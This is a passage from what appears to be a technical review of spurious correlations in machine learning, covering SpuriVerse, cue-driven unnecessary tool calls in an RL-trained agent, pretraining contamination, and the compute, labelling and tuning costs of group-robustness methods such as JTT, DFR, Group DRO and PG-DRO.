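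Prompts that warn about spurious cues have helped somewhat. Yang and colleagues built SpuriVerse, a benchmark of 1,364 multiple-choice questions about images, from the 194 errors that reviewers accepted. It covers 124 spurious cues, each with one original question and ten on generated images. In a typical case, a person holds an umbrella in the sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. On the original questions, all 15 models they tested in 2025 scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, partly because these questions began as GPT-4o's mistakes. Asking the model to describe possible spurious features before answering raised scores on these questions from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o and from 37.9% to 51.6% for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

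Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images for some of the cues worked better, raising its accuracy on original questions with other cues from 35.2% to 78.4%. However, this held-out set had only about 25 questions, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points. The model may have learned partly to avoid the most obvious answer, which helps on the held-out questions but leads to errors on many others.

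### Agents that choose tools

In *Spurious Tool Use* (September 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether spurious correlations also affect actions. They used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems, rewarding correct final answers. The model could search the web or run Python code. They added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, for which search is useful, then tested the model on math problems with and without the cue.

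| Cue | Searches on DeepMath, without and with cue | Searches on GSM8K, without and with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Tag resembling a web index entry | 2.7%, 22.6% | 0.9%, 40.1% |
| Instruction on how to format the answer | 1.7%, 23.4% | 0.0%, 9.5% |
| Tag reading "reference" | 1.8%, 9.5% | 1.2%, 21.3% |

The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems that the model had not trained on. In the web index tag experiment, accuracy on DeepMath was almost the same with the cue (53.4%) as without it (54.0%), because the model could search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. A developer who checks only final answers would miss this behavior.

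The group framework works fairly well for measuring this. The type of question takes the place of the label, the cue is the spurious attribute, and the rate of unnecessary tool calls replaces accuracy. Math problems with a cue are a group with no training examples. The framework is worse at predicting when a shortcut will form. When Yang and colleagues instead put code-related cues on the math problems, unnecessary Python calls on factual questions hardly increased, although the groups were just as unbalanced.

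They think this happened because the model had to become good at using a tool before it could link a cue to that tool. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on math stayed flat. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-related cues on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. But the comparison includes only one task that the model learned and one that it didn't, so other differences between search and Python could also explain the result.

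The strength of the correlation had a large effect. The formatting instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points when every example with that cue was a factual question and by 11.7 points when 80% were, but did not raise them when 70% were. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is uncertain.

To fix this, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Cue-driven searches fell to almost zero, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. They report these results only for math problems, where search isn't needed. A model that had stopped searching entirely would do just as well on those problems, so a developer should also check that the trained model still searches when a factual question requires it.

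### Unknown pretraining data

A pretrained model may have seen the test images before, which makes its benchmark results less reliable. The earlier experiments mostly avoid this problem. CelebA and the bird photographs in Waterbirds have been public for many years, and the datasets behind image-text models come from the web. Sarridis and colleagues note that the 400 million image-text pairs behind the original CLIP are proprietary, so outsiders can't check them. Neither they nor Zhu and colleagues measure how much the training data overlaps with their benchmarks. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), which studies links between sentence patterns and topics, has the same problem with GPT-4o and Llama 4.

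Overlap between the pretraining data and the benchmark could change the results in either direction. A model that has seen a bird's photograph with its species name may recognize the bird on any background, which would make worst-group accuracy higher than it would be on new photographs. But a waterbird's original photograph probably showed it on water, so the same exposure could strengthen the spurious link between bird and background. For CelebA, a caption with a celebrity's name might not help the model classify hair color at all.

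The hotel profiles in *Selective Tie Learning* avoid part of this problem, because the researchers generated them for the experiment. A project's own unpublished images have the same advantage. If a pretrained model does well on Waterbirds but poorly on the unpublished images, possible reasons include contamination, a harder task and less familiar inputs.

When a model's pretraining data are secret, a developer also can't count the training examples in each group. On Waterbirds, the developer can see that only 56 training images show a waterbird on land, and can expect more errors on that group. With a pretrained model, the weakest group may be one that is common in the project's own data, so the developer has to find it by testing the model on a few dozen labeled examples of each group that matters.

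## Measured costs in compute, annotation and tuning

A correction that adds little compute to a single run can still require a lot of compute when a developer has to choose its settings. Another may use almost no compute but need weeks of annotation.

### Run times on one graphics card

Gourabathina and colleagues timed six methods, each on an RTX8000 graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Each figure is the time in minutes for one complete run with one combination of settings, including the initial ERM training. DPE replaces the last layer with several classifiers that compare each example with learned prototypes.

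| Minutes per run | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25 | 158 | 146 | 61 |
| MARLA | 27 | 167 | 165 | 73 |
| AFR | 27 | 169 | 167 | 73 |
| DPE | 40 | 254 | 258 | 116 |
| JTT | 76 | 480 | 442 | 186 |
| GIC | 120 | 767 | 758 | 335 |

AFR and MARLA, which keep the trained network fixed, take about 5% to 19% longer than ERM. JTT takes three times as long as ERM, and GIC about five times. The JTT ratio is almost exactly 3.03 on all four datasets, which is odd because the length of its two training runs depends on settings that normally differ between datasets. The JTT ratio is therefore best read as a rough guide.

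The table leaves out balancing and Group DRO. Balancing by reweighting or upsampling doesn't change the time per image, so it should take about as long as ERM. An epoch of Group DRO also takes about as long as an epoch of ERM, but Group DRO may need more epochs. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion*, Group DRO reached its best validation result on Waterbirds after about 92 epochs, whereas the ERM runs in the table lasted 50.

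According to the paper, batches with equal numbers of examples from every group require slow training because they repeat the smallest groups many times per epoch and leave out most of the largest one. A network that learns quickly fits the small groups before it has seen most of the large ones. With a learning rate 1,000 times higher and a weaker L2 penalty, Group DRO stopped after about 15 epochs, but its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.3%.

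### Why published times disagree

*Discovering Latent Groups* reports times for the neural classification tree and several older methods on an H100, a much newer and faster GPU. ISIC is the archive of skin images.

| Minutes per run | Waterbirds | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | 112.9 | 337.4 | 130.3 |
| JTT | 567.4 | – | – |
| DFR | 19.7 | 148.2 | 64.6 |
| EIIL | 14.3 | 47.7 | 236.2 |
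| ExMap | 20.5 | 70.4 | 177.7 |
| Neural classification tree | 28.1 | 41.6 | 105.8 |

JTT on Waterbirds takes 567 minutes here, compared with 76 on the slower card. The paper attributes the long time to repeating every image in the error set 50 times. The error set has about 260 images, so an epoch grows from 4,795 images to about 17,500, or 3.6 times as many. This explains only part of the difference, and the two runs probably also had different numbers of epochs. A developer can avoid the longer epochs by multiplying the loss on the error-set images by 50 instead of repeating them.

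The times within this table aren't fully comparable either. DFR and ExMap both train a network with ERM and then refit its last layer, but ExMap also computes and clusters heatmaps, so it would always take longer if the ERM stages were the same. On CelebA it takes less than half as long as DFR, which means the ERM stages must have differed. The paper timed each method with its published settings, and the times reflect those settings as much as the methods. The table has no times for ERM or Group DRO, so it can't show how much time each correction adds.

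The tree is fast on CelebA partly because, after the first round, each epoch uses only as many images from each branch as the smallest branch contains. Keeping the earlier layers frozen throughout would save more time, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.0% to 42.3%. The tree's first round lasts only one epoch on that dataset, so the frozen layers had hardly adapted to the task. DFR avoids this problem by starting from a fully trained network.

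### One budget in forward passes

Counting forward passes gives a comparison that doesn't depend on the graphics card. A forward pass runs one image through the network. Training also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients. The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so each image in a training step counts as three forward passes.

Suppose a project has 200,000 training images and 20,000 held-out images, and trains a ResNet-50 for 20 epochs:

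- One training run takes 200,000 × 20 × 3 = 12 million forward passes.
- Extracting the features of the held-out images takes 20,000 passes, one six-hundredth as many.
- A search over 16 settings with three random seeds each takes 48 × 12 million = 576 million passes if every run trains the whole network.
- The same search over last-layer methods takes no further passes once the features are stored.

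Storing the features takes little space. With 2,048 features per image at four bytes each, the held-out set of 20,000 images takes up about 164 megabytes. Fitting a classifier to the stored features also takes little computation. Computing one score per image for the whole set takes about 41 million multiplications, roughly 1% of what a ResNet-50 needs for a single image.

Scaling up the CelebA times gives an estimate of three to four hours for one full training run on an RTX8000 and about a week for the 48-run search.

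Counting passes through the network underestimates the time last-layer methods take in practice. On CelebA, running a fifth of the training images through the network once adds about 0.4% to the number of passes, but MARLA's measured time was 5.5% longer than ERM's. Loading the images and fitting the correction also take time. Stored features describe only one fixed version of each image, so a developer who wants random crops or flips has to extract features for every version.

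### Tuning costs more than a single run

In experiments with only one known group attribute, Gourabathina and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for JTT and DFR, 10 for MARLA, and 12 for AFR on CivilComments. If each JTT combination took as long as the timed run, the search on CivilComments would take 184 hours. MARLA needs one ERM run and ten short corrections, which would take less than six hours even if it extracted the features again for each correction. JTT takes three times as long as MARLA for a single run, but would take more than thirty times as long for the full search.

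The paper estimates that all its experiments took 500 to 800 GPU hours, equivalent to 190 to 300 ERM runs on CelebA. That total excludes many older methods, whose results came from earlier papers. The search for the neural classification tree used 50 to 100 trials per dataset. On CelebA, that would take 35 to 69 hours on an H100 if each trial took as long as the final run.

Developers can reduce the number of runs without trying fewer settings. Joshi and colleagues ran 16 combinations once, then repeated only the best three with three seeds each. This takes 25 runs instead of 48, which would be 300 million passes rather than 576 million in the example above. A good combination may be dropped if its first run is unlucky.

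Reducing the number of settings can change which method looks best. Take two made-up methods. Method A reaches 90% worst-group accuracy with one in ten of its possible settings, and method B reaches 85% with half of its settings. Both reach 70% otherwise. If the developer picks settings at random and always recognizes the best result, the expected accuracies are:

| Settings tried | Method A | Method B |
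|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.4% | 83.1% |
| 16 | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| 50 | 89.9% | 85.0% |

Method A may have the higher best accuracy while more of method B's settings come close to its best. A paper with a large search would then recommend A, but a project limited to three runs should use B. Published results usually give only the best accuracy, not the share of settings that come close to it, so they don't show this difference.

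Real rankings are similarly fragile. JTT's large lead over ERM on CelebA disappeared when Idrissi and colleagues searched 50 hyperparameter combinations for every method. In *Progressive Data Expansion*, a new training method called PDE scores 90.3% on Waterbirds, 3.6 points more than Group DRO. But *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023), published the same year, reports 90.7% for Group DRO, which would remove PDE's lead.

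Unequal hyperparameter searches make this worse. In the experiments with one known attribute, Gourabathina and colleagues used a single hyperparameter combination for ERM, Group DRO and classifier retraining. When the known attribute on CivilComments was whether a comment mentions Black people, Group DRO still scored 66.7%, slightly above MARLA's 66.1%, and a wider search might have raised its score further.

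A short search also has to cover the right range. MARLA's γ controls how much extra weight goes to examples the network predicts badly. The best values were about 1 to 8 for images but 500 to 5,000 for text, because BERT gave most correct labels a probability close to 1. If two comments differ by 0.03 in this probability, the ratio of their weights is only 1.3 with γ = 8 but more than three million with γ = 500. A developer who copied the setting from an image dataset to a text dataset would get almost equal weights and might conclude that the method doesn't work. With stored features, trying values across several orders of magnitude takes minutes.

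Methods that infer groups take the most compute to tune. With 16 settings for inferring the groups and 16 for training, trying every combination takes 256 training runs. Joshi and colleagues suggest first checking the inferred groups against a small labelled validation set, which reduces this to 16 inference runs and 16 full training runs. At four hours per training run, this saves 960 hours of training. Labelling 400 images for the check would take about half an hour at five seconds each. Joshi and colleagues found the check somewhat less reliable for SPARE than for the other methods they tested.

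### Group labels against compute

Ghosal and Li measured how worst-group accuracy changes with the number of group labels. Their method, PG-DRO, trains a small classifier to predict the spurious attribute from a few labelled images, then uses its predictions in Group DRO. It keeps the predictions as probabilities. If the classifier thinks a landbird's background is 70% likely to be water, 0.7 of that image counts toward the group of landbirds on water and 0.3 toward landbirds on land. With q_ig as the share of image i that belongs to group g, and n_g as the sum of these shares, the objective is

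minimize the maximum over g of (1/n_g) · Σ q_ig · loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + C/√n_g

The table shows worst-group accuracy when 100%, 10% or 5% of the validation set has group labels. SSA also predicts the attribute but assigns each image to one group. The JTT and SSA results come from the paper that introduced SSA.

| Dataset and share labelled | JTT | SSA | PG-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 100% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
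| Waterbirds, 10% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 90.3% |
| Waterbirds, 5% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 89.2% |
| CelebA, 100% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CelebA, 10% | 81.1% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| CelebA, 5% | 82.2% | 86.7% | 89.4% |

On CelebA, PG-DRO reached 89.4% with 988 group labels. Group DRO reached 88.7% with all 182,637 training and validation labels, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the two are about equal. At five seconds per label, the smaller set takes 82 minutes to annotate and the larger one 254 hours. Training PG-DRO's additional classifier takes far less than 254 hours, so on this dataset it makes sense to use more compute and fewer labels.

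This small number of labels is enough because the project already has the class labels, and the new classifier only has to recognize gender. About 410 of 988 random CelebA faces are men, which is plenty to learn from, although only about nine of those men are blond. The method would need many more labels if the attribute itself were rare, like an unusual type of medical device. Nine blond men are far too few to choose between models, so a project would need additional labels for validation.

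The Waterbirds results are less relevant to real projects. Five percent of the validation set is only about 60 images, but half have land backgrounds and half have water, with the same mix of birds on each. A classifier trained on these images to predict the background can't use the bird as a clue. A classifier trained on a random sample from a skewed dataset could, and it might then put minority images in the wrong group.

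More compute can't entirely replace labels. JTT uses labels only for model selection, yet it lost 10.9 points on Waterbirds when the share of labels fell from 10% to 5%. With so few labels, a larger search would mainly increase the chance of selecting a model that scored well on the validation images by luck.

### Removing training data

Training on fewer images also saves compute. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a group-balanced subset is less than 5% of the data, so an epoch takes less than 5% as long. *Progressive Data Expansion* compares training on such a subset with Group DRO and with its own method, PDE.

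| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced subset only | 86.9% | 86.1% | 64.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.7% | 86.3% | 69.4% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 71.5% |

Training on the subset matches Group DRO on both image datasets with a small fraction of the compute. On CivilComments it is almost 5 points behind, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points between runs, and its average accuracy is 83.7%, compared with 92.2% for ERM. A project that trains on a subset should therefore repeat the run with different random draws, which is feasible because each run takes little compute.

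PDE starts with the balanced subset and then adds the remaining images in small batches, ten at a time on Waterbirds. This second stage raised worst-group accuracy by 3 to 4 points on all three datasets, so the images left out of the subset did contain useful information. In a test on synthetic data, adding the remaining data gradually gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 74.2% for adding it all at once.

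On Waterbirds, PDE reached its best result after the equivalent of about nine epochs, a tenth of what Group DRO needed. This comparison excludes the compute used to tune hyperparameters, and PDE adds three: the length of the first stage, the number of data additions and the size of each addition. PDE also needs group labels for the training data.

Data pruning removes examples according to some measure of their usefulness, usually without group labels. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) found that networks learn a spurious correlation mainly from a few of the examples that contain the spurious feature. Its method removes small subsets of the data that include these examples, without the developer having to know the feature. Removing so little data shortens training only slightly, so the benefit is mostly better accuracy.

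Pruning becomes dangerous when it removes the examples that break the correlation:

- **Random pruning** keeps the proportions but not the numbers. If a developer keeps 10% of Waterbirds, about six waterbirds on land remain.
- **Removing difficult examples**, which people often do to get rid of wrong labels, can eliminate a minority group. JTT's first model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so discarding its errors would leave seven.
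- **Removing easy examples** is safer for the minority, but it also increases the share of mislabelled images in what remains.
- **Balancing the classes by discarding** removes minority examples when they belong to the larger class, as the landbirds on water do.

A developer can check for this by labelling a random sample of the discarded images. If the minority is 1% of the data but 10% of the sample, the pruning rule is removing the wrong examples. Pruning also has to save more compute than scoring the data uses. A rule that needs a fully trained network to score the data saves nothing unless the developer trains several more models on the pruned set.

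### One dataset under two budgets

We return to the project with 200,000 training and 20,000 held-out images, and we assume that a full run takes four hours. One class makes up 10% of the images. In a tenth of that class, the background doesn't match the usual pattern, so the rarest group is 1% of the data. The other class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The images have class labels but no background labels.

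The small budget is one day on one graphics card and four hours of annotation. The larger budget is two weeks on the card and 40 hours of annotation. The table lists the steps in order, and the small budget covers the first five.

| Step | Card time | New background labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fit a linear classifier to a public network's features and inspect its errors | minutes | none |
| 2. Train one ERM model, and label held-out images meanwhile | 4 hours | 2,400 |
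| 3. Measure the ERM model on each group | minutes | none |
| 4. Refit the last layer with several methods and settings | minutes | none |
| 5. Try 16 settings on a class-balanced subset | 13 hours | none |
| 6. Label training images and tune on a group-balanced subset | 4 hours | 24,000 |
| 7. Tune ERM on all the data | 100 hours | none |
| 8. Tune Group DRO with predicted backgrounds | 100 hours or more | none |

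Step 1 comes first because the developer has to suspect the background before anyone can label it. In step 2, the annotator labels 400 images of the more common class and all 2,000 held-out images of the rarer class, which should include about 200 from the rarest group. This takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Half of the labelled images are used for refitting and choosing settings, and the other half only for measuring the result.

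If step 3 shows no gap larger than the margin of error, the developer can stop after four hours. Otherwise, step 4 is the correction that requires the fewest resources to try. DFR can use 100 images per group, and class-balanced refitting or AFR can use the other held-out images too.

Step 5 is feasible because each run on the 40,000-image subset takes 48 minutes. The subset keeps all 2,000 training images of the rarest group, since they belong to the smaller class. If the rarest group were in the larger class, the subset would lose most of it, and the developer should reweight the classes instead, which would leave time for only about five full runs.

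With the larger budget, labelling takes priority over long training runs. Labelling the 20,000 training images of the rarer class and 4,000 of the other takes 33 hours. This provides a subset of 8,000 images, with about 2,000 from each of the four groups. Training on the subset takes ten minutes, so a 25-run search takes about as long as one run on the full data.

Steps 7 and 8 test whether the remaining images add anything. Labelling all the training images for Group DRO would take 278 hours, so step 8 uses the existing labels to train a background classifier, as Ghosal and Li did. The first seven steps take about 121 hours of the two weeks, which leaves enough time to train Group DRO for twice as many epochs as ERM. JTT needs three times as much compute as ERM, so the same search would take 300 hours. If the developer also wanted a tuned ERM model for comparison, that search would not fit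 in the time left after step 6.
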